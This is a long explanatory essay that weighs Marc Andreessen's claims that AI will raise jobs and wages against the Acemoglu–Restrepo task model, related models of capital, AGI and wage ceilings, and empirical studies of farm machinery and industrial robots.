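# Does AI productivity growth raise wages? Andreessen's claim and the Acemoglu–Restrepo task model

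## What Andreessen claims about AI, jobs and wages

When a new technology lets an economy produce more with the same number of workers, the extra income can go to workers as higher pay, to customers as lower prices, or to the owners of machines and software as profit. People disagree about who will receive the extra income from artificial intelligence (AI), and the American investor Marc Andreessen takes a different view from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo.

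Marc Andreessen helped create Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argued that AI will raise productivity and that higher productivity will bring more jobs and higher wages. *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces evaluating operations* (Rugaber, 2026) describes him as a major investor in AI. His financial interest is a reason to examine each step of his argument, but it doesn't make any step wrong. In papers published from 2018 to 2022, the economists Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, and Pascual Restrepo of Yale model production as a set of tasks. They show that automation can raise output while lowering the wages of some or all workers.

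### The terms

Productivity is output per worker or per hour of work. If ten bakers make 1,000 loaves a day, their productivity is 100 loaves each. The marginal product of labor is the extra output from one more worker. If the ovens are crowded and an eleventh baker would add only 60 loaves, the marginal product is 60. In a competitive market, the marginal product determines the wage. If loaves sell for $3, the owner gains $180 a day from another baker (ignoring the cost of flour) and will pay up to that much.

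The real wage is the money wage divided by the price level, and it measures how much the wage can buy. A wage of $180 buys 60 loaves at $3 each, or 90 loaves at $2. The labor share is the fraction of income from production that goes to workers as pay. The bakery takes in $3,000 a day and pays its ten bakers a total of $1,800, so its labor share is 60 percent.

If bread is the only good, these quantities fit together in one line:

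real wage = productivity × labor share

Here the real wage is 100 loaves × 0.6 = 60 loaves. The equation is true by definition, so the disagreement is about what AI does to the labor share. If productivity doubles and the labor share stays at 60 percent, the real wage doubles to 120 loaves. If productivity doubles but the labor share falls to 30 percent, the bakers still earn 60 loaves, and if the share falls further, they earn less than before.

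The St. Louis Fed's *Examining the “Lump of Labor” Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020) defines the lump of labor fallacy as the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to be done. According to the blog Angry Bear, the name goes back to the economist David Schloss, who met a worker who felt guilty about making washers with a machine because he thought he was taking away another man's work. Schloss saw that cheaper washers sell in larger numbers, so there can be more work making them.

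### The argument of June 2023

Andreessen thinks that people who expect AI to cause mass unemployment are repeating the washer-maker's error, the lump-of-labor fallacy. He was already making this argument when a critic at EconoSpeak (2014) replied that he knew nothing about the history of the idea and that the fallacy itself was phony. His 2023 version has five premises, each followed here by a note on whether it concerns the number of jobs or the level of wages.

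1. Technology lowers costs and prices, because firms get more output from fewer inputs. (Jobs, by way of the next premise. It also raises the real wage of anyone whose money wage holds up.)
2. Customers spend what they save on other things. The new demand leads to new production, including whole new industries, and these employ the people whom machines replaced. (Jobs.)
3. Employers pay workers according to their marginal productivity, and technology raises it. If a worker's own employer will not pay more, a rival will, out of self-interest. (Wages.)
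4. Every major technology in history has led to more jobs at higher wages. Andreessen recalls two recent scares, over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s, and observes that by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. (Both.)
5. Even if machines replaced all existing human labor, the cycle would repeat. Prices would fall to almost nothing, demand would explode, and entrepreneurs would hire people and AI as fast as they could to meet it. If AI then took over that work too, the same thing would happen again at a higher level. (Both.)

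Andreessen writes that technology "generally" increases the number of jobs in an industry and raises wages there. He says the upward cycle never ends if a market economy can function normally and firms can introduce technology freely, and that AI "may" cause the great boom. But he concludes, without any qualifier, that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". Taken literally, that is false, since whole occupations have disappeared. His premises support, at most, a claim about the total number of jobs.

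They also support the claim about jobs much better than the claim about wages. If the amount of work is not fixed, the washer-makers may all find work, but this does not determine what they will earn for a day of it. In the simplest textbook labor market, when demand for labor drops, wages fall until employers want to hire everyone willing to work at the going rate. So a person can reject the lump of labor fallacy completely and still expect pay to fall, as Acemoglu and Restrepo do. Their displacement effect, the fall in labor demand when capital takes over workers' tasks, does not depend on the amount of work being fixed.

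That leaves the wage claim resting on marginal productivity and on history. Andreessen reasons that a worker in a business full of technology is more productive than one in a traditional business, and that competition will therefore push up the worker's pay. But "more productive" can refer to the average output per worker or to the output one more worker would add. If new ovens let ten bakers make 2,000 loaves instead of 1,000, output per worker has doubled, but an eleventh baker might add 120 loaves or only 40, depending on the ovens. If the eleventh baker would add 120, rival bakeries will bid for bakers, as Andreessen describes. If it is 40, they have no reason to, and the same self-interest pushes wages down. Andreessen writes "generally," which leaves room for such cases, but he doesn't explain when they arise.

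The appeal to history is stronger, since people today earn far more than people did before the mechanical loom. But an average over centuries can hide long periods when wages fell for large groups, and the real wages of some groups of American workers fell after 1980. The historical record also covers only technologies that left people plenty of tasks machines could not do, so it's weak evidence about a technology that can do every task.

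This last point bears on the thought experiment in which machines replace all existing labor. Andreessen relies on an idea he takes from the economist Milton Friedman, that human wants and needs are endless. If so, demand for goods and services is endless too, and so is demand for whatever produces them most cheaply. But wages would rise only if entrepreneurs had a reason to hire people for the new work, when machines had just proved able to do all of the old work. People might be better at some of the new tasks, or customers might prefer to deal with a person. Andreessen doesn't give such a reason, and without one, output could keep growing without wages rising.

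Andreessen also addresses the worry that the owners of AI will collect all the gains, which he treats as a revival of Marx. He replies that the maker of a technology profits most by selling it to everyone. Tesla began with an expensive sports car and moved to cheaper models, which made its chief executive, Elon Musk, the richest man in the world. Cars, electricity and mobile phones all spread the same way, and by mid-2023 anyone could use advanced chatbots from Microsoft and Google for free. He concludes that customers capture most of the value, provided that AI companies have to compete in a free market. He argues that inequality in the United States comes instead from the sectors that resist technology most: housing, education and health care.

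This has held up well as an account of who gets to use AI, but it doesn't address pay. A translator benefits from having a free chatbot, yet may lose much more in income from translations if clients have the same chatbot, partly because it is free.

### What he said before and after

Three months before the essay, Andreessen had defended the same conclusion with a nearly opposite argument. In a March 2023 newsletter post, *Why AI won't cause unemployment*, reposted on Grapevine, he promised to make the standard economic arguments later but said he did not think they were even needed, because AI was "already illegal" for most of the economy. As Mollman reported in *Marc Andreessen* (2023), he distinguished lightly regulated sectors such as software and televisions, where technology lowers prices and improves quality every year, from education, health care, housing and government, where rules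 keep technology out and prices rise. On his account, the regulated sectors therefore take up a growing share of the economy, in the limit 99 percent. He concluded that AI could not raise overall unemployment even if the pessimists were right about what it can do.

To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose that 20 of every 100 workers are in the fast sector and 80 in the slow one, and that AI doubles productivity only in the fast sector. If people want the two kinds of output in the same proportions as before, the fast sector then needs only about 11 workers, and the other 89 work in the slow one. Total output makes a one-time gain of about 11 percent.

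Andreessen's two arguments from 2023 are compatible, because the June essay predicts a boom only if AI can be adopted freely. If the March post is right, that condition fails across most of the economy, and the barriers that protect jobs also hold back the productivity growth that was supposed to raise wages. Together, the two arguments imply that AI will cause little unemployment but won't raise wages much.

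Andreessen's next statement attracted more attention and more misreading. On January 25, 2025, in a post that Benzinga reproduces, he wrote that a world in which AI makes human wages crash is, "logically, necessarily", a world in which productivity soars and "prices for goods and services crash to near zero". Landymore, in *Top AI Investor Says Goal Is to Crash Human Wages*, took this to mean that AI must crash everyone's wages before utopia can arrive. But Andreessen was describing what else would have to be true if wages crashed, not predicting or recommending a crash. He meant the claim to reassure, since it implies that AI has not crashed wages as long as prices are nowhere near zero.

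Whether workers would gain in such a world depends on which falls further. Real wages rise when prices fall by a larger percentage than money wages. Take a worker who earns $1,000 a week and spends it on identical baskets of goods at $100 each, and then cut the money wage in half:

| Case | Weekly wage | Price of a basket | Baskets per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1,000 | $100 | 10 |
| All prices fall 80 percent | $500 | $20 | 25 |
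| All prices fall 30 percent | $500 | $70 | 7.1 |
| Prices fall 80 percent for two-fifths of the basket and stay put for the rest | $500 | $68 | 7.4 |

In the 80 percent case the worker's money wage has halved and the real wage has risen to two and a half times its earlier level, which is Andreessen's "consumer cornucopia". The last row is awkward for him because it is the economy he described in March 2023, in which goods that technology can reach get very cheap while housing, health care and education do not. There the worker loses about a quarter of the real wage even though many prices have collapsed. Part of the basket could also stay expensive for reasons other than regulation. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) points to land and energy as essential inputs that investment cannot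 expand. It includes a guess of about one in three that wages will crash below what a person needs to live on within 20 years, but that figure is one forecaster's hunch, and the point about land does not depend on it.

The word "necessarily" is also open to doubt. If machines did people's work for slightly less than people had charged, wages could fall a long way while prices fell only a little. This possibility is central to Acemoglu and Restrepo's work, and if they are right about it, the absence of near-free goods is no reason to think wages are safe.

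In 2023 Andreessen said that technology makes prices fall and wages rise. In the 2025 post he defended a weaker claim, that if wages fell, prices would fall so far that people would still live well. This holds only for people who still have some income or savings, because someone with no wage, savings or public support could not buy a basket of goods even if its price fell from $100 to $20.

In March 2026 Andreessen shared with approval a text that he credited to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so its wording should not count as his. In May his firm, a16z, returned to the jobs argument in *The AI job apocalypse is a complete fantasy*. In July the US Federal Reserve named Andreessen, Asha Sharma of Microsoft and the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who was on leave at Anthropic, to lead a task force on productivity and jobs. The task force is meant to inform the Fed's policy judgments. The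 agenda in the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026) lists Andreessen in the closing discussion on November 16.

Andreessen's remarks at the conference were closer to the newsletter post than to the essay. *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI* (Brown, 2026) quotes him as saying that "both utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed" by the economic impact of AI. He said that health care, education and housing "are not legally allowed to have rapid change", which would limit both job losses and productivity gains, and that the economy might go on stagnating. In the 2023 essay he had written of the most dramatic boom of all time, so this is a large change in forecast, even if the underlying theory has stayed the same.

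Other speakers gave him some reason to doubt the forecast. Andreessen had described health care as closed to rapid change, but Erik Wexler, who runs the health system Providence, said that AI tools for transcribing appointments were saving some physicians two to four hours of paperwork a day. This is one executive's account of doctors' time, and it does not show that care has become cheaper.

Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, asked whether the benefits of AI would go to workers, to consumers through lower prices, or to the owners of capital, according to EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026). The task force has not settled on an answer. Max Levchin, chief executive of the lending company Affirm, said at the conference that AI had made the company's engineers five times more productive and had cut the cost of developing new features by 80 percent. If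 engineers' pay makes up most of that cost, the two figures are consistent only if pay has stayed the same, because five times the output at an unchanged salary reduces the cost per feature to one-fifth. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the engineers have so far received none of the gain, but they are round numbers from a conference stage and may not describe any actual payroll.

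## How automation can raise output and lower wages

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) presents a model in which output per worker can rise while the marginal product of labor falls, even if everyone stays employed.

### Tasks, machines and people

Making a shirt involves tasks such as design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales. The model treats all production as a set of tasks and orders them on a scale from N − 1 to N, with those that suit people best at the top. Capital, which includes software as well as machines, can do any task up to a point I, and only people can do the tasks above it. The model assumes that capital is cheaper than labor for every task it can do, so capital does everything up to I and labor does the rest.

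Automation raises I, as when robots became able to weld. New tasks that suit people, such as database design, raise N. The scale always has length one, but the model does not assume a fixed amount of work (the lump of labor fallacy), because people and machines can do any quantity of each task. The fixed length is only a convenience for measuring shares, and Acemoglu and Restrepo note that nothing major changes if the scale runs from 0 to N.

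Acemoglu and Restrepo measure labor demand by the wage bill, which equals output times the labor share. Automation cuts costs and raises output, so firms want more labor in the tasks that people still do. Much of what Andreessen says about lower costs and new demand falls under this productivity effect. (With several industries, a composition effect also raises total labor demand if spending moves to industries that pay out more of their income in wages.) But automation also takes tasks away from people, and this displacement effect always lowers the labor share, so the wage bill can rise or fall. New tasks also have a productivity effect, but their reinstatement effect raises the labor share, so they always increase labor demand.

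Augmentation, which makes workers more productive in tasks they keep, changes neither I nor N. Its effect on the labor share depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms shift from one input to another when relative costs change. At an elasticity of 1, the share of spending on each task stays constant, so augmentation doesn't change the labor share and pay rises in step with output. Augmentation could reduce labor demand if the elasticity were below 1 minus the labor share, because firms would then need fewer of the more productive workers and would have little other work for them. With a labor share of 60 percent, that threshold is 0.4, and Acemoglu and Restrepo use an estimate of 0.8, which is well above it.

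Labor demand also rises when machines get better at tasks they already do. For example, replacing a welding robot with a faster one helps the people who work around it, but a robot that takes over painting from people may leave them worse off.

Automation's effect on labor demand depends on how much money it saves. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that workers have less to fear from brilliant automation than from "so-so technologies", which displace people but save little. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced human agents with something most people consider worse. The saving also depends on what the displaced workers earned, so the same machine can raise labor demand in a country where those workers are scarce and well paid, and reduce it in one where they earn less.

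### The wage in numbers

When the elasticity of substitution is 1, the labor share is simply the length of the scale that belongs to people, which Acemoglu and Restrepo write as Γ:

Γ = N − I

Adding 1 percent more workers then adds Γ percent to output, so the marginal product of labor, and with it the wage, is

W = Γ × Y/L

where Y is output and L is the number of workers. This is the bakery equation again, with Γ as the labor share. Andreessen's premise leaves out Γ, and automation lowers it.

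Suppose that people start with 60 percent of the tasks and that employment doesn't change. The figures in this table are invented:

| Case | Γ before | Γ after | Change in output | Change in the wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation with a small saving | 0.60 | 0.57 | +2% | −3.1% |
| Break-even | 0.60 | 0.57 | +5.3% | 0 |
| Automation with a large saving | 0.60 | 0.57 | +10% | +4.5% |
| Automation, then some new tasks | 0.60 | 0.59 | +4% | +2.3% |

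In the top row, each worker produces 2 percent more on average, but the wage falls to 0.95 × 1.02 = 0.969 of its previous level. Everyone still has a job, but the displaced workers have moved into the remaining tasks, where an additional worker adds less output than before, so employers can hire at the lower wage.

If the stock of capital is also fixed, the 2 percent gain requires machines that do the newly automated tasks at about half the cost of human labor. For wages to break even, the machines must cost about a sixth as much as labor, and the 10 percent gain requires about one twenty-fifth. So a technology that halves the cost of a task, which most firms would welcome, can still be so-so for wages.

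In the last row, new tasks give back two of the three points that labor lost. Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 paper *The Race between Man and Machine* gives a reason to expect something like this. Automation makes labor cheaper relative to capital. Inventors then have less to gain from automating another task and more to gain from inventing tasks that use people, so the economy tends to correct itself. This is an argument for optimism, but the correction works through labor becoming cheap, which does little to help the affected workers. Inventing new kinds of work can also take a long time. In the same model, if capital is cheap enough in the long run, the correction fails and machines take over every task.

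### Why cheaper production may have to raise wages

Holding capital fixed makes sense over a year or two, but over a generation firms can build as many machines as they find profitable. Letting capital grow leads to a much better argument for Andreessen's conclusion than the one he gives.

Take an economy with one good, whose price is 1, and one kind of labor. Returns to scale are constant, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. Competition keeps the price equal to the cost of making one unit, which depends on the wage W, the rental price of capital R and the state of technology θ:

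1 = c(W, R, θ)

Now let a new technology cut that cost by g percent at the old wage and rental price. The price is still 1, so for small changes W and R must rise just enough to use up the saving:

labor share × % change in W + capital share × % change in R = g

If savers will supply any amount of capital at the same rental price, R does not change, and

% change in W = g ÷ labor share

The productivity effect is positive for any technology worth adopting, including a so-so one. Firms that can produce below the market price want to expand. They can get more machines at the going rate but can't hire more workers at the going wage, so they bid up wages until the cost saving is gone.

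Applying the result to the top row of the table changes the wage effect from negative to positive. Just after the automation, capital is scarce and earns an unusually high return. Investors therefore build more until the return is back to normal, by which time the capital stock has grown by roughly 18 percent and output by about 9 percent. The wage, which had fallen 3.1 percent, ends up nearly 4 percent above where it began. The labor share is still 57 percent, so a falling labor share does not prove that wages are falling.

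In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) prove the result in a more general setting, comparing economies that have fully adjusted to different levels of technology. With many goods and many kinds of labor, better technology raises the average real wage as long as investment goods, such as machines, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and most data show them getting cheaper. Even if that condition fails, at least one kind of worker must gain. In the published version, Caselli and Manning (2019) write more mildly that new technology is "unlikely" to lower everyone's wages.

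Acemoglu and Restrepo dispute whether the assumptions describe a real economy, not the mathematics. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) derives the same equation for wages and the return on capital, and includes a later paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo among the models in which any improvement in technology must raise the average wage.

### When workers differ or capital is scarce

The average wage can rise even when some workers' pay falls. Suppose the workforce in the example is split equally between clerks and nurses, and each group starts with 30 percent of income. The same half-price machines take over only clerks' tasks, reducing the clerks' share to 27 percent, and capital is again available at a fixed rental price. In the long run, output and nurses' pay both rise by about 9 percent, while clerks' pay falls by nearly 2 percent. The average wage rises by almost 4 percent.

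Caselli and Manning accept that most workers could lose in this way. They point out that the government could tax the winners to compensate the losers, and that workers can change occupations, as when a clerk becomes a nurse. If people can move freely between occupations, relative wages stay fixed and everyone gains. They consider free movement a fair approximation over long periods, because employment in many occupations has changed enormously while relative wages have changed only modestly. But they have in mind people choosing an occupation at the start of their careers, and free movement is much less plausible for a fifty-year-old clerk.

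The assumption about capital matters even if all workers are alike. Caselli and Manning acknowledge that wages could fall if new technology raised the interest rate, but they call this a hypothetical possibility and say they can't see what would cause it. Moll and colleagues supply a cause. In their model, families build up fortunes and from time to time lose them, because an heir spends the money or a business fails. Somebody must then save the capital all over again, and people save faster only for a higher return. The return on wealth comes out as

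r = ρ + pσα

where ρ is people's impatience, p is the rate at which fortunes disappear, σ measures how reluctant people are to postpone spending, and α is capital's share of income after depreciation. Automation raises α, so it raises r permanently, and owners of capital keep part of the gain. If p is zero, workers eventually get all of it. If p is above some threshold, the average wage falls for good.

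In one simulation by Moll and colleagues, automation raises capital's share of income from 34.5 to 43 percent between 1980 and 2014, roughly as happened in the United States. They assume that each automated task becomes 30 percent cheaper, which lowers total costs by only 2.5 percent. Output rises by 11 percent, and the return on wealth rises from 6.5 to 7.2 percent. The average wage is 3 percent lower in 2020 and 1 percent lower in the long run. Small changes in the return matter because capital is such a large part of costs. A 10 percent rise in capital's rental price adds 3.45 percent to costs, more than the 2.5 percent that automation saves.

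The supply of capital in this model responds strongly to returns, growing by about 50 percent when the return rises by one percentage point. But the result depends on the 30 percent saving that Moll and colleagues chose, which they describe as a fairly small productivity gain. With a large enough saving, the average wage would rise in their model too. They also estimate that the return on investors' wealth has risen by between 0.5 and 2 percentage points since 1980, although the interest rate on safe government debt fell. That fits their mechanism, but returns may have risen for other reasons, such as weaker competition.

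Caselli and Manning's result can also fail if competition weakens. If a new technology lets firms charge a bigger markup over cost, they can keep the saving as profit. And if production also needs a resource in fixed supply, the owners of that resource can collect the gain instead of the workers. Caselli and Manning mention a rare earth used in robots as an example.

### If machines can do all the work

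All these results depend on labor being scarce, and it no longer is in Andreessen's thought experiment, where machines replace all existing human work. In the task model, each round of his cycle requires N to move ahead of I again, so someone must keep finding tasks that people do better than machines.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, examines what happens to wages if such tasks never run out and if they do. It ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines master increasingly complex ones. If there is no limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, and automation advances slowly enough, wages can rise forever. This case is the closest thing to Andreessen's cycle in the formal literature. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages can start falling well before then if automation advances faster than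 the supply of capital grows.

A more popular argument for optimism comes from David Ricardo's theory of trade. Even if AI is better than people at everything, it cannot do everything at once, so it should concentrate on what it does best and leave the rest to people. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe a version in which AI is to people as people are to ants, and still gains from trading with them. The argument is sound, but it shows only that people will have work at some positive wage, not how high that wage will be.

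Nobody will pay a person more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work, which puts a ceiling on wages for that work. Suppose computing rents for $20 an hour, because drug designers will pay that much for it, and a computer can translate 100 pages an hour. Each page then costs 20 cents, so a person who translates five pages an hour can earn at most $1 an hour. If the rental price of computing drops to $2 an hour, that person can earn at most 10 cents an hour.

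Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models a whole economy based on this ceiling. (He has sat on an advisory council for Anthropic since May 2025.) He assumes that AI can do every kind of valuable work with enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He calls work such as producing energy or food bottleneck work, because the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary.

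Ricardo's division of labor, in which people and computers specialize in different tasks, does not last for bottleneck work. If only people did some of this work, its quantity would stay fixed while the computers' output kept growing, and eventually it would be profitable to move computers into the human tasks too. Similarly, in trade theory, a country vastly larger than its trading partner makes both goods and sets their relative price. People can keep working alongside the machines, but they earn only the value of the computing power they save. Those who do supplementary work that nobody has automated earn even less than the cost of replicating their skills, because otherwise the work would be worth automating.

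Growth then comes from computing power, and the labor share falls toward zero. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, describe this decoupling of growth from human labor as central to Restrepo's answer. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that an economy's computing power might eventually reach 10^54.

Even so, total wages in Restrepo's model never fall below their level before AI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, and competition makes employers outside the zone match what the workers would earn there. The translator's dollar buys more because computers have also made other goods cheap, which is close to what Andreessen wrote in January 2025. But the proof assumes that labor and computing power are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land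 and energy, its workers would have to outbid data centers for them. Restrepo thinks the harm to wages would be limited, since AI would help expand the supply of both. The proof also uses an economy with no computing power as its baseline, so it does not guarantee that wages will stay above today's level.

Any particular worker can still lose. If computing power is the constraint, total wages rise smoothly as automation proceeds, although a given skill can lose ground for a while. If computing power is plentiful and algorithms are the constraint, each breakthrough automates its tasks all at once, and total wages can drop suddenly. When a machine takes over a worker's last remaining task, that worker loses any wage premium their skill had earned.

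The ceiling applies only where the machine does the same work. Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch, and asks who would insist on a human therapist if an AI as good as the world's best were always available. He may be right about therapy, but people still pay to watch humans play chess, even though programs have beaten the best players for decades. When customers are paying for the person, a cheaper machine doesn't limit the wage, which depends instead on how much people want to spend on work done by humans.

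## What earlier automation did to wages

Nobody can observe what wages would have been without tractors or robots, so economists compare periods, groups of workers, regions, countries or firms that had more automation with those that had less. Such a comparison can show that a town with many robots fell behind a town with few, but not whether robots made both towns richer, because a gain that both share doesn't change the difference between them. Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies comes from this limitation.

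### Tracking whole industries over time

Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2019 paper estimates how much displacement and reinstatement took place in the United States after the Second World War. No agency records which tasks machines take over, so Acemoglu and Restrepo start from the labor share of each industry, which agencies do record. The labor share moves when wages change relative to the cost of capital, even if no task changes hands. They calculate that part, the substitution effect, and attribute the rest to tasks moving between people and machines:

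change in task content = % change in labor share − substitution effect

If an industry's labor share falls by 5 percent and the substitution effect explains 1 point, the other 4 points count as displacement. If the change left after subtracting the substitution effect is an increase, it counts as reinstatement. This assumes that an industry doesn't both automate and create new tasks within the same five years. When it does, the two effects partly cancel out and the method understates each.

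Added up across industries, the estimates look like this:

| Percent per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Wage bill per person | +2.5 | +1.33 |

The first period had plenty of automation, but new tasks added almost exactly as much labor demand as automation removed. After 1987 displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed down, which together reduced labor demand by about 10 percent over the thirty years. In manufacturing, displacement alone reduced it by about 30 percent. The wage bill per person hardly grew at all between 2000 and 2017. (It is total pay divided by the whole population, so it also rises when more people take jobs, even if nobody gets a raise.)

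These figures fit Andreessen's claim better than Acemoglu and Restrepo's discussion of them might suggest. Growth in the wage bill per person slowed by about 1.2 percentage points, and slower output growth accounts for nearly 0.9 points of that. So most of the slowdown came from weak productivity growth, as Andreessen would expect, and less than a third from the changing balance of tasks.

Acemoglu and Restrepo suspect that the two are connected. New tasks raise productivity, so an economy that creates fewer of them grows more slowly, and so-so automation does little to make up for it. They also point to the US tax code, which subsidizes equipment and taxes employment, encouraging firms to install machines that are barely better than the workers they replace. They consider these ideas worth investigating but admit they don't have complete answers.

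### Farm machines after 1850

Nineteenth-century American farming is an example of new work outweighing displacement. Horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced hand labor, and between about 1850 and 1870 the labor share in agriculture fell from 33 to 17 percent. Agriculture was then about a third of the economy, so the displacement was very large, but total labor demand still rose.

Part of the reason is that production and employment moved from farms to industry, which paid about half of its income to workers. Each dollar of income that moved added roughly 30 cents to total pay. The labor share within industry also rose, from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890, which Acemoglu and Restrepo take as a sign of new tasks. Factories that made farm equipment or milled cotton needed workers, and later offices did too.

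Another large wave of automation won't necessarily have the same result. Labor was scarce in the United States at the time, so replacing a worker with a machine saved a lot of money. Acemoglu and Restrepo use this to reinterpret the historian John Habakkuk's hypothesis that scarce labor helped the American economy grow faster than the British one. The move out of farming also took people into a sector with a much higher labor share. The US economy's shift from manufacturing to services after 1987 brought no comparable gain, because those two sectors have similar labor shares.

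### What else could lower the labor share

An estimate of automation inferred from a remainder also includes everything else the calculation leaves out. If firms gain market power and raise their markups, the labor share falls even if no machine has taken over a task. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge this and say that employers' growing power over wages could also distort the estimates. As a partial check, they show that task content moved further against labor in industries with more robots or more routine jobs, and in labor's favor in industries with more new job titles.

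Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, give a better answer by measuring automation directly, from each industry's adoption of robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery. These measures account for 45 percent of the changes in industry labor shares from 1987 to 2016. Automation was evidently a major cause, but the other 55 percent reflects other causes or automation that the measures miss. The displacement figure of 0.70 percent a year is therefore best read as a rough estimate.

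### Comparing groups of workers

In their 2022 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo mainly investigate whose wages automation affected. They divide American workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race, and whether they were born in the United States, then estimate what share of its tasks each group lost to automation. The share is high for groups that did routine work in industries that automated quickly, such as machine operators in factories that bought robots.

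Between 1980 and 2016, wages grew more slowly for groups of workers that lost more tasks. In the basic regressions, task losses account for 50 to 70 percent of the differences in wage changes between groups. Standard measures of the older explanation, that new technology makes educated workers more productive, account for about 10 percent. The result holds after controlling for markups, market concentration, the decline of unions and imports from China. This answers most of the market-power objection, at least for relative wages.

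The 50 to 70 percent figure concerns how groups' wages changed relative to each other, so it doesn't show how far wages fell or whether anyone became poorer. If automation had also raised every group's wage by an extra 20 percent, the regressions would have given the same result, because a gain common to all groups goes into the constant term.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate wage levels with their full model, which adds the common gain from higher productivity, shifts in spending between industries, and "ripple effects", which arise when displaced workers compete for other people's jobs. Ripple effects spread the losses across more workers. In the model, automation lowers the real wages of white men aged 26 to 35 with only a high-school diploma by 13.3 percent without ripple effects and by 5.5 percent with them. Including ripple effects turns a 2.6 percent gain for Hispanic women aged 36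 to 45 who did not finish high school into a 3.3 percent loss, because other displaced workers compete with them.

In the full model, automation cut real wages by 8.8 percent for men without a high-school degree and by 2.3 percent for women without one. It reduced real wages for 131 of the 500 groups, or 42 percent of the 1980 population. Yet the average wage rose by 5.2 percent over the 36 years, and total factor productivity (output for given inputs) rose by 3.4 percent.

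The productivity gain is small because the tasks that machines took over were worth only about 10 percent of GDP, and Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that automating a task made it 30 percent cheaper. That makes the gain about 3 percent. The 30 percent figure comes from studies of industrial robots, and they have no data on how much the savings differed for software or other machines. If those saved much more, the model would understate the gain in wages.

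The rise in the average wage comes from the model's assumption that firms can get any amount of capital at a constant cost, not from the data. Under that assumption, the saving of 3.4 percent, divided by a labor share of about 65 percent, must raise the average wage by 5.2 percent. In the simulation by Moll and colleagues, where capital becomes more expensive, the average wage falls slightly. Automation's effect on the average wage after 1980 is therefore small in both models, but positive in one and negative in the other.

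Andreessen could fairly reply that his claim is about technology in general, while these estimates cover only automation and leave out new tasks. Total factor productivity grew by 35 percent between 1980 and 2016, and about nine-tenths of that growth came from sources other than automation.

### Robots in American towns

Industrial robots are easier to study than automation in general because an industry federation counts them. It defines a robot as a machine that can be reprogrammed for several tasks and works without an operator, which excludes cranes and textile looms. From 1993 to 2007, the United States added about one robot per thousand workers, and western Europe added 1.6.

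*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compares American commuting zones, areas where most residents also work. It counts a zone as exposed to robots if many of its people worked in industries that later adopted them, such as car manufacturing. An American industry might buy robots because it was already in trouble, so the paper predicts adoption from how the same industries in Europe adopted robots.

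Compared with a zone with no exposure, the average zone lost 0.39 percentage points of its employment rate and 0.77 percent of its wages. That is about six jobs for each robot, including jobs in shops, construction and personal services that depended on local spending. The exposed zones had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990, which makes it less likely that they were already declining. The estimates would still be wrong if some other change affected the same industries in both the United States and Europe. Acemoglu and Restrepo test the most likely alternatives, including import competition, and conclude that these don't explain the result.

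Some of the gains from robots go to people outside the towns that lose jobs and wages. Robots make cars cheaper for buyers everywhere, and the robots' owners live all over the country. After using a model to add these gains, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. The local estimates come fairly directly from data, but the national ones depend on how well the model captures the gains elsewhere. The national losses are also small. A wage that grows by 1 percent a year makes up the loss in about five months, so robots alone cannot explain decades of stagnant pay.

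### Robots in other countries

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found more favorable effects in *Robots at Work* (2018), which compares industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual growth in output per hour, or roughly 5 percent over the whole period, and lowered the industries' output prices. Total employment did not fall significantly, but low-skilled workers' share of it did. *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (2015), their earlier summary for the World Economic Forum, reported that robots had raised wages and had no significant effect on the labor share.

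The insignificant estimate for the labor share is weak evidence against the task model, which predicts that the share falls in any industry that automates. The data may have been too noisy to detect a change, and Acemoglu and Restrepo do find a fall in the industries that adopted robots.

The wage results are easier to reconcile. When a factory cuts staff, nearby shops lose customers, an effect that a comparison of towns picks up but a comparison of industries misses. An industry's average wage may also rise just because its lowest-paid workers leave. The effects probably differ between countries too. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that firms in Germany, Japan and South Korea adopted robots because middle-aged production workers were becoming scarce, so each robot saved more money than it would have in the United States.

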